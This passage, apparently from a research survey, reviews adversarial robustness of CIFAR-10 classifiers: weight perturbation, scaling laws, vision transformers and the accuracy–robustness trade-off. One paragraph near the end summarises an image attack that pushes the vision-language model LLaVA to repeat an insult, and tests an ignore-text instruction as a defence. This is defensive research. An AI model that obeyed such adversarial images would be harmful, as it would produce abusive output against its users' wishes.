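Wu and colleagues measured the sharpness of the loss surface by moving all the parameters some distance in a random direction, attacking the altered network afresh, and recording how much the loss rose. Earlier attempts had found no clear connection between sharpness and robustness, but they had reused attacked images made for the original network, which were less effective against the altered one. With fresh attacks, Wu and colleagues found that the surface stayed flat up to the best point of training, around the 103rd pass, and became steadily sharper as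 the generalization gap widened. Across several training methods, including TRADES and MART, a flatter surface went with a smaller gap. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found similar correlations with different measures of flatness.

A correlation does not settle whether sharpness causes the gap. Wu and colleagues therefore tried to flatten the surface on purpose, with a method called adversarial weight perturbation. It attacks the parameters as well as the images:

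min over θ of [ max over v of the average of ( max over δ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ) ]

The average runs over the training images. In each layer of the network, the change v can be at most a small fraction of the size of the parameters, 0.5% in the main experiments. (The limit is relative because multiplying one layer's parameters by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can leave a ReLU network's output unchanged.) One training step works as follows:

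1. Attack each image in the batch with PGD, as usual.
2. Move the parameters one step in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch, within the limit.
3. Compute the gradient for the ordinary update at these worsened parameters.
4. Undo the worsening and apply the update to the original parameters.

The method lets the parameters settle only where the loss stays low for all nearby parameter values, and it adds about 8% to the training time. In the ResNet-18 experiments, it raised the best robust accuracy under PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%. In a run with a somewhat larger limit, it raised the final accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73%. Random changes to the parameters did not help in this way. They flattened the loss surface only when they were so large that the network could hardly learn.

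Weight perturbation also improves robust accuracy under AutoAttack. On wide networks, it raised PGD training from 52.60% to 54.04% and TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%, while the clean accuracy of TRADES rose slightly. It added only half a point to the 59.53% already reached with extra unlabelled images, perhaps because more data and flatter minima partly solve the same problem.

Flatness alone does not make a network robust, however. Of all the methods that Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy. A network can reduce the gap by learning less. When Wu and colleagues allowed parameter changes of 2%, the gap shrank further, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

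Sharpness is also hard to separate from label noise. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a method that softens the training labels and produces networks with a flatter loss surface than ordinary adversarial training does. Noisy labels may be one reason the network ends up in a sharp region of the loss surface. If so, the two explanations describe the same process, first through the data and then through the parameters.

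### A training loss that does not track the error

Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the attack's use of cross-entropy in place of the error count. This substitution is justified when training the classifier, because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it far enough forces the error down too. But the attacker tries to raise the error, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error rises.

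Robey and colleagues propose giving the attacker and the training different goals. The attacker maximizes the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, while the training still minimizes cross-entropy on the resulting image. An attacker who finds the largest possible lead finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. They call the game non-zero-sum because the two sides no longer compete over the same quantity, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

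They report that networks trained this way do not suffer from robust overfitting, and they suggest that using the wrong loss in the attack causes it. This is probably too strong, because blended labels and weight perturbation each remove most of the late drop without correcting the mismatch: the attack still maximizes cross-entropy. The new formulation also leaves peak robustness about the same. Blended labels raise the peak by less than 2 points, and weight perturbation by about 3 at most. Several methods can evidently remedy the late drop of 6 to 9 points, but none of them brings robust accuracy on new images anywhere near 84%.

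### When lower training error is not enough

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a method that minimizes the robust error on training examples can fail however much data it has. In their setting, a learner chooses from a fixed class of classifiers. Suppose the class has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible combination). For ordinary accuracy, the classifier with the fewest training errors will then be nearly as good as the best one in the class, given enough data.

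A simplified version of their construction shows how this fails under attack. It uses 300 points, far apart, whose correct label is always "positive". Each classifier in the class answers "positive" almost everywhere, but has 100 holes, single places where it answers "negative". Each hole is near a different one of the 300 points, close enough for an attacker to move that point into it. The class contains one classifier for every possible choice of 100 points. No two classifiers share a hole, so the VC dimension of the class is only 1.

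Suppose the data come from 200 of the 300 points, and one classifier in the class has no holes near any of those 200. The learner sees 100 of them and can easily find a classifier with no holes near those, so its robust training error is zero. But that classifier's holes must be near the 200 points the learner has not seen, and the learner cannot tell which 100 of these belong to the data. On average, 50 of the holes will be near unseen data points, so the attacker succeeds on a quarter of the data. With 300 points, more examples would eventually solve the problem, but Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such constructions of growing size into a single class, for which no fixed number of examples is enough.

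The problem is solvable if the learner may output a classifier from outside the class, which is called improper learning. Here, the learner can use the majority vote of any three of the classifiers. Since no two share a hole, at most one of them outputs "negative" at any point, so the majority is right everywhere. Montasser and colleagues prove that for every class with a finite VC dimension, and for every kind of attacker, some improper method learns to be as robust as the best classifier in the class. The number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

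This resembles CIFAR-10, where a network resists attacks on nearly all its training images but is still vulnerable near most new ones. However, Montasser and colleagues deliberately chose where their classifiers would be vulnerable, to defeat every learner that stays within the class. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that staying within the class is enough if the collection of regions in which its classifiers are vulnerable also has a finite VC dimension, and suggests that most natural problems meet this condition. For neural networks, the line between staying within the class and leaving it is less clear, because three networks and a vote can be combined into one larger network, which ordinary training could in principle find.

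## How much do more data and larger models help?

Training on additional images makes networks more robust, as we would expect if they lose their robustness on new images because they train on too few. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the best network trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images has 58.09% robust accuracy, five points more than the original TRADES network of 2019. The best network trained with additional images has 73.71%. Part of that difference comes from larger networks, which mostly appeared together with the larger training sets.

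### The record since 2019

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) made the first large gain after TRADES by adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training set. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al., 2020) used a much larger network. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) revised the random alterations that developers make to training images. Later that year, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) replaced the extra photographs with images from a generative model. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) used a better generative model, and *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu et al., 2023) redesigned the network. Bartoldson and colleagues took the record in 2024 with more and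 better images and a larger network.

The table gives the leaderboard's best known robust accuracy. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the network's depth in layers and the second is its width as a multiple of the basic version's.

| Year | Method | Extra training images | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
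| 2019 | TRADES | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | Photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 100 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
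| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 50 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng, Xu and colleagues | 50 million synthetic | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Several of these papers entered more than one network, so we can estimate how much each ingredient contributed. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-70-16 with and without the extra photographs. Adding the photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points, from 57.14%, and clean accuracy by almost 6 points. They also trained a WideResNet-28-10 with extra photographs, which reached 62.76% robust accuracy. The WideResNet-70-16 has about seven times as many parameters and scored 3.1 points higher. The benefit of more depth soon levels off. With a million synthetic images, Rebuffi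 and colleagues went from 60.73% to 64.20% by moving from a 28-layer to a 70-layer network, but reached only 64.58% with 106 layers.

The jump in 2023 came mainly from the quality of the images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the synthetic-image runs of 2021 and 2023 used the same network and batch size, and both made 2,000 passes. The 2023 run used half as many different images but scored 4.6 points higher. On the smaller WideResNet-28-10, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reached 63.38% with 100 million images, while a table in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists 63.35% for Wang, Pang and colleagues' method with one million.

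Changes to the architecture and the loss helped much less than more data and larger models. The redesigned network of 2023 added 0.4 points to the record with the same number of synthetic images, and so did Cui and colleagues' decoupled version of the KL penalty on WideResNet-28-10. The leading models still use the TRADES loss. Bartoldson and colleagues used Wang, Pang and colleagues' training recipe, with ten PGD steps per image and a TRADES penalty weight of 5, but changed the network size and the training data.

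### How a generator trained on CIFAR-10 can help

Synthetic images help, which is surprising because the generative model is trained only on CIFAR-10 images that the classifier could also train on.

The best current generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, developers start with pure noise and have the model remove the noise over several steps. The result resembles the training images without copying any one of them, which matters because copies would be useless here.

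One benefit is that the classifier has less opportunity to memorize. A network that makes 2,000 passes through 50,000 photographs sees each of them 2,000 times, and adversarial training overfits badly under those conditions. With 50 million synthetic images, it sees each one once or twice. Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while training a network of another type, a vision transformer, for 1,000 passes, and tested it with 40 steps of PGD:

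| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Real images add little once the training set includes the synthetic ones. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on synthetic images alone, and it reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record a year earlier. The first row of the table probably exaggerates the benefit of synthetic images, because Wu, Song and colleagues did not stop training early, and a network trained only on the 50,000 photographs needs early stopping most.

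Synthetic images may help for reasons beyond reducing memorization. A diffusion model has to learn which variations of a frog still make a plausible frog, and its design builds in assumptions about what images look like. The classifier picks up some of this from the generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* offers some support for this explanation. Adding the diffusion model's internal representations of images as an extra training signal improved robustness beyond what the synthetic images gave, without lowering clean accuracy, so the images evidently convey only part of what the diffusion model has learned.

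CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs contain enough information to train a classifier with more than 70% robust accuracy, since synthetic data made from them has produced one. Direct adversarial training on the photographs failed to extract that information. Schmidt and colleagues' lower limit on the number of examples applies to every learning method, including one that first trains a generator and then a classifier. If CIFAR-10 were too small for this level of accuracy, no amount of synthetic data made from it could have produced such a classifier.

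### Measuring image quality

To study quality, Bartoldson and colleagues needed a number for it. They used the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A standard network processes both sets, and each set is then summarized by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the network's internal signals:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

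Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and lower is better. Images from the diffusion model EDM had an FID of 35.54 with 5 denoising steps, 6.79 with 7 and 1.82 with 20. Two later generators, PFGM++ and Discriminator Guidance, reached 1.76 and 1.65.

### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Language model developers use these formulas to plan expensive runs. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training that account for image quality.

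Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on images from seven generator settings. For four of the settings, they made 100 million images each and trained every network on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million of them. For the other three, they stopped at 30 million. They also did one run on 300 million images, for a total of 233 combinations of network and dataset. The networks saw each image essentially once, so a larger dataset always meant more new images. After each run, they attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD and recorded the TRADES loss.

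Their main formula is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network being too small, the second is the loss due to too little data, and E′ is what remains when both are unlimited. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The other two quantities depend on image quality:

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

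E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Worse images therefore raise the floor and shrink the data term, so adding more of them helps less.

A second fit converts loss into accuracy under PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The record network makes a good test, because it is larger than any network in the grid and trained for longer. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples. (The leaderboard lists 300 million synthetic images, and both figures are right. Bartoldson and colleagues had 100 million images from each of their three best generators. They went through two of these sets one and a half times and the third twice, which makes 500 million samples. They also replaced one sample in eight with a real CIFAR-10 image, so the true number of passes through the synthetic sets is slightly lower, and each real photograph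 came up about 1,250 times.)

With an FID of 1.65, the network term is 0.059, the data term is 0.075 and the floor is 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 73.6%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, slightly above the formula's prediction, though the real images mixed into the training set may have raised it.

More data and larger models would not remove most of the remaining loss. Giving the record network ten times as many parameters would add 1.9 points of accuracy, and training it on ten times as many images would add 2.3. Doing both would bring accuracy to about 78% and take a hundred times the computation.

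### What a training run costs

Bartoldson and colleagues found that the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is about

7,822 · N · D

and that this was never off by more than 1%. The usual rule for language models is 6·N·D, so adversarial training costs about 1,300 times as much per parameter and sample. Both the attack and the type of network contribute.

Ordinary training takes about as much compute per image as three forward passes through the network, one to compute the output and two to compute the gradient with respect to the parameters. TRADES with ten attack steps takes 27, so each training step needs nine times as much compute. The clean prediction takes one, the ten attack steps take two each, and the final loss and its gradient take six. The rest of the difference arises because a convolutional network applies the same weight at many positions in the image, about 145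 on average for these networks, whereas a language model uses each weight once per word fragment.

Wang, Pang and colleagues' record run from 2023 shows how the formulas help with planning. Their network had 267 million parameters, and 2,000 passes of 50,000 samples make 100 million samples. The cost was

7,822 × 267 million × 100 million ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations.

If the compute budget fixes the product of the parameter count N and the number of training samples D, the loss is lowest where α·A/N^α equals β·B′/D^β. Because α and β are almost the same, the network term A/N^α and the data term B′/D^β should be roughly equal at that minimum. In this run they were about 0.064 and 0.109, so the network was too large and was trained on too few images. With the published constants and an FID of 1.65, the best split is roughly 93 million parameters and 290 million samples.

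Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters on about 340 million samples, using the same compute budget. It reached 71.59%, against 70.69% for the network more than three times its size. Its images came from three generators instead of one and were slightly better on average, so not all of the gain is due to how the budget was split. The smaller network also takes less compute to run, and reaching a given loss with a network half the optimal size takes only about 10% more training compute.

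The best way to divide computation between a larger network and more training images also depends on the quality of the generated images. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' fits, most additional computation should go into a larger network when the images come from the worst generator, because adding more bad images helps little. With the best generators, the network and dataset should grow at about the same rate.

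### The ceiling at 90%

As model size N and dataset size D grow without limit, the predicted loss falls to a floor. With today's best generator, the floor is 0.561, which corresponds to about 84% accuracy. With perfect images (an FID of zero), the floor is 0.48 and accuracy levels off at about 90%, close to Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of human accuracy on attacked images. They calculate that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. They conclude that scaling alone is impractical and that the field needs more efficient methods.

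The practical part of this conclusion is well supported, because the formula predicted the results for two sets of images not used to fit it and came close for the record run. Few people will want to spend a hundred times as much to gain four points.

The figures of 90% and 10³⁰ are much less certain. The record run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, so 10³⁰ is some 700 million times as many. Under the formula, the best use of that many operations is to train a network with a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of images. The largest network in the grid had 316 million parameters, and the main fit used no dataset larger than 100 million images. Tiny errors in the exponents hardly affect predictions within the grid, but they cause very large errors in predictions this far outside it.

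The conversion from loss to accuracy is also doubtful at that range. The formula gives a loss of about 0.73 for the largest network in the grid with the most and best images, well above 0.48, and the relation may not stay linear between those values. It must stop being linear at some point, since the straight line gives accuracies above 100% for losses below 0.34. A more elaborate formula in the same paper, which also fits the worst images, gives a minimum loss of 0.52 with perfect data, which the same line converts to 87% accuracy. An FID of zero is also an extrapolation, from 1.65, and FID takes only means and covariances into account.

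The constants describe WideResNets trained with one recipe, and Bartoldson and colleagues say that other types of network need testing. A different architecture might have a lower floor or approach it faster. In that case, the limit on robust accuracy would come from the method rather than the problem itself.

### Vision transformers

Wu, Song and colleagues tried a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small squares, here 2 by 2 pixels, and lets each square draw on information from all the others. Convolutional layers instead combine neighbouring pixels first. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images, so they need more data. Earlier robust transformers did poorly on CIFAR-10, and the best of them on RobustBench has 57.58% robust accuracy.

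With Wang, Pang and colleagues' 50 million synthetic images and the TRADES loss, transformers overtook the WideResNets that had trained on the same data. Wu, Song and colleagues report these results under AutoAttack:

| Network | Parameters | Passes | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
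| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Larger transformer | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

(Another table in the paper gives 74.94% for the last network.) They also used a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, but it raised a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy by only 0.1 points, so it does not explain the advantage.

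The last row is 1.26 points above the leaderboard's record. Wu, Song and colleagues stress that their network has fewer parameters than the record holder and was trained on fewer and slightly worse images. But it probably needed more computation. The smaller transformer takes 21.85 billion operations to classify an image, or 257 per parameter, against 145 per parameter for WideResNet-70-16. If those ratios hold for the larger models, the best transformer needs about one and a half times as much computation per image as the record network. Both processed 500 million samples during training. The first two rows are stronger evidence for transformers, because the smaller one scores higher with little more than half the computation.

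Wu, Song and colleagues base their claim of 74.97% on their own run of AutoAttack. Their network is not in the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust networks in this category, none published after 2024. The result is plausible because the training method is standard and the network has none of the components that usually mask gradients. But MeanSparse lost its apparent record when it was tested with an adapted attack, so it is unclear who holds the record until the 74.97% is independently verified.

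Even if the result is correct, the transformer classifies about 2,080 of the 10,000 test images correctly when they are clean but incorrectly when they are attacked. That is slightly more than for the official record holder, because the transformer improves clean accuracy by more than it improves robust accuracy.

### Data or model size?

According to the scaling laws for CIFAR-10, data and parameters are almost equally valuable. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that robustness improved more with parameters than with data on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. The paper compared 36 existing models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and measured how often an attack changed a correct answer. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points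 lower for every tenfold increase in parameters.

Larger models are usually trained on larger datasets, so the separate figures for size and data each partly reflect the other's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated both effects together, the effect of size hardly changed, at 12.5 points, but the effect of data fell almost to zero, at 0.46 points. The choice of images mattered more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data were slightly less robust.

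The study measures a different kind of robustness, so its findings do not contradict the CIFAR-10 results. Its attacks cover pictures with geometric patterns, shift their colours or replace photographs with drawings. They have no size limit and do not use the model's gradients. The models differ in architecture and method as well as size, and most had ordinary training. A white-box attack within 8/255 would probably defeat nearly all of them. In both studies, adding poor images achieved little.

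### More computation at test time

All of these methods use their computation for training, but a defender can also use more computation to classify each image. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) mentions two older ways to do this. In randomized smoothing, the defender classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the most common label. In the other method, the defender adds noise to the image and has a diffusion model remove it before classification, hoping to remove the attacker's changes too.

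The paper is about language models that reason at length before they answer. Longer reasoning made many text attacks less successful, but it helped much less against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that such images fooled one of these models 46% of the time, and 39% with the most reasoning tested.

McDonald and colleagues think that extra computation helps a model only if it can already interpret an attacked image. They compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, with no, some and extensive adversarial training. Each picture contained an insulting sentence, and they used a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 to try to make the model repeat it. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce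 the insult. After 300 attack steps, the loss for the version with extensive adversarial training was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. For the version with some adversarial training, the instruction raised the loss only from 7.0 to 7.2. The attack succeeded against the version with none.

These are not CIFAR-10 classifiers, and a WideResNet cannot follow written instructions. Still, the result suggests that test-time computation adds to adversarial training but cannot replace it. RobustBench's rules would also keep many test-time defences off the leaderboard, so their scores would be hard to compare with 73.71%.

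## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

More data and larger models have raised clean and robust accuracy together, but robust networks still misclassify more unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the data, no training method can avoid it. Otherwise, better methods or more images could eliminate it.

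### How large the cost is

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with three attack budgets. They also tried attacking only half of the images in each batch. With ordinary training, the same network reached 92.20% clean accuracy. In the table, the test attack has the same budget as the training attack.

| Budget | Clean, all attacked | Robust, all attacked | Clean, half attacked | Robust, half attacked |
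|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

The loss in clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget, from less than 3 points to more than 12. Mixing clean images into the training batches does not eliminate this loss. At 8/255, it raises clean accuracy by 5.2 points but lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points.

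Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate an ordinary network would have been. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. It compares each one with the best ordinary result listed on Papers with Code, a website that collects published scores, and with an ordinary network of the same architecture. For about half of the networks, no ordinary score exists for the same architecture, so the benchmark uses a closely related one. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy the robust networks lose on average.

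| Leaderboard | Robust networks | Loss against best ordinary network | Loss against same or related architecture | Loss against same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The comparison with the best ordinary network overstates how much accuracy is lost to robust training, because part of the difference comes from architecture. Comparing networks with matched architectures is fairer, but it gives old and small networks the same weight as the most robust ones. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks average 87.49% clean accuracy, while the ten most robust average 93.65%.

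Robust classifiers now lose much less clean accuracy than they once did. Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost 7.9 points compared with the same network under ordinary training. Wang, Pang and colleagues' 2023 network has 93.25% clean accuracy, 2.1 points below the 95.34% of the ordinary network VanillaBench compares it with. The 2.1-point gap probably understates the loss, because the ordinary network has a related rather than identical architecture and did not train on the 50 million synthetic images used for the robust one.

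### A problem with an unavoidable conflict

These measurements show how much accuracy existing methods lose, but not whether a better method would lose less. Tsipras and colleagues therefore constructed an artificial problem in which no possible classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

The problem has two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of one strong feature, x₁, and d weak ones:

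x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

xⱼ = η·y + zⱼ for each weak feature

The zⱼ are independent Gaussian random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and η is small. With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all of them predicts it very well. Suppose d is 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and η is 3/√d, or about 0.054. The average of the weak features is then about 0.054 for a positive input, with a standard deviation of 0.018, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

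Now the attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or about 0.108. Subtracting this from each weak feature of a positive input moves their average from 0.054 to −0.054. A classifier that relies on the average is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature falls only from 1 to 0.89, so it keeps its sign.

A classifier might combine the two kinds of feature more cleverly, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that this cannot help much. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the budget is at least 2η, then

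robust accuracy ≤ (p/(1 − p))·δ

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%.

The proof uses the fact that some attacked inputs look exactly like unaltered inputs of the other class. In 95% of positive inputs, the strong feature is +1. The attack gives the weak features of these inputs the same distribution as those of a negative input, which makes them indistinguishable from the 5% of negative inputs whose strong feature is also +1. The classifier must therefore answer "positive" at the same rate on both groups. This answer is wrong for the negative inputs, and a classifier with a total error of 1% can give it on at most a fifth of them, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. So it is correct on at most a fifth of the attacked positive inputs in the first group, or 19% of all positive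 inputs. Making its errors on other inputs instead would raise its accuracy under attack by less.

At 95% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is also limited to 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches that limit. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training of a linear classifier finds this solution, while ordinary training finds one with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy (for a slightly larger η).

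### What the construction assumes

The limit applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution of the data, so more training examples would not help. It holds only if the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If p were 1, a classifier could use that feature alone and be perfectly accurate and robust.

It also depends on a budget large enough to change the most probable label. An unaltered input with a positive strong feature and weak features that average −0.054 is almost certainly negative, so even an ideal observer would misjudge a positive input that an attack had made to look like this. The interval example in the TRADES paper also depends on such a budget, but the CIFAR-10 budget is meant to be too small to change the correct label.

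Tsipras and colleagues anticipate the objection that people classify images both accurately and robustly. They reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile patterns that people ignore. Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, existing networks may get part of their accuracy from such patterns and lose it when adversarial training stops them from using the patterns.

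A small experiment with linear classifiers that distinguish the handwritten digits 5 and 7 gave some support for this. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by how much the attacker could change the image. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a robust classifier without using any attacked images. Adding weaker pixels then raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

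### How far apart the classes are

The main reply comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), including Hongyang Zhang, who had also worked on TRADES. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they measured how close CIFAR-10 images of different classes come to each other in the ℓ∞ norm. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move two images to the same point only if they differ by at most 16/255. The closest pair of training images from different classes differs by 0.212, or about 54/255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220, or about 56/255. Both distances are more than three times the 16/255 limit.

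When classes are this far apart, choosing the class of the nearest known image is both accurate and robust on the measured images. An unaltered frog from the training set is at distance 0 from the nearest known frog and at least 54 levels from every image of another class. After an attack of 8 levels, it is at most 8 levels from the nearest frog and at least 46 from any other class, so the rule still chooses "frog". The rule withstands any change smaller than 27 levels.

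Yang and colleagues prove this for any data in which the classes are at least 2r apart. The rule's score for class i is

fᵢ(x) = dist(x, class i)/r

and the class with the lowest score wins. Moving the input by some distance changes each score by at most that distance divided by r. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit on its slope Lipschitz. At each image in the data, the correct class leads by at least 2. A change of size r can therefore shift two scores by 1 each, which is just enough to bring them level.

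To check that a neural network can represent such a classifier, they trained a wide ResNet with access to the CIFAR-10 test images. It classified 100.00% of them correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. Because the network trained on the test set, these scores don't measure its performance on unseen images, but they do show that the architecture has enough capacity to classify the test images accurately and robustly.

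The two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data are not separated in this way. They overlap because Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in image classification is "not intrinsic".

### Why existence is not enough

The separation result does not guarantee that a classifier will generalize to new images. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurement after giving the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The smallest distance between training images with different labels was then 0.125 (about 32/255), and the smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image was 0.098 (25/255). These distances are smaller than with the real labels, but still well above 16/255. By the same theorem, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists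 for the randomly labelled images too, even though it could not be used to predict the random label of a new image.

The rule is guaranteed to work within 27 levels of the training images, but a typical new image is more than 100 levels from all of them. At that distance, the nearest training image in the ℓ∞ norm is a poor guide to a new image's class. With random labels, about nine in ten training images count as belonging to another class, so the nearest of these is usually the nearest training image of any kind. Its average distance from a test image is 0.475, or about 121 levels. With the real labels, the nearest training image of a wrong class is barely farther away, at 0.479 on average, or about 122 levels.

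Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the dataset, and that an unlimited sample might contain pairs of images from different classes that are closer together. They argue that such pairs must be rare, since the test set contains none.

A robust classifier can be hard to learn even if the classes are well separated everywhere. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) assumes that a perfectly accurate and robust linear classifier exists. Under a condition on the shape of the data, the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy does not depend on the dimension. Earlier work had proved a lower bound for robust learning proportional to d/n, where d is the dimension and n is the number of examples. The 2020 paper proves a lower bound specifically for separated data, so separation does not make robust learning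 as easy as ordinary learning.

Yang and colleagues' own training runs point to the same difficulty. The table includes gradient regularization, which penalizes a steep loss instead of training on attacked images. The last column estimates how steeply a network's outputs change within the budget around test images. The attack is 10-step PGD.

| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images | Steepness |
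|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularization | 94.90% | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% | 13.1 |

Adversarial training hardly lowers clean accuracy on the training images. The network classifies 99.84% of them correctly without an attack and 93.45% with one, so it has learned to be both accurate and robust on them. Clean accuracy drops by about 10 points only on test images. If accuracy and robustness conflicted on individual images, the conflict should also have appeared in training.

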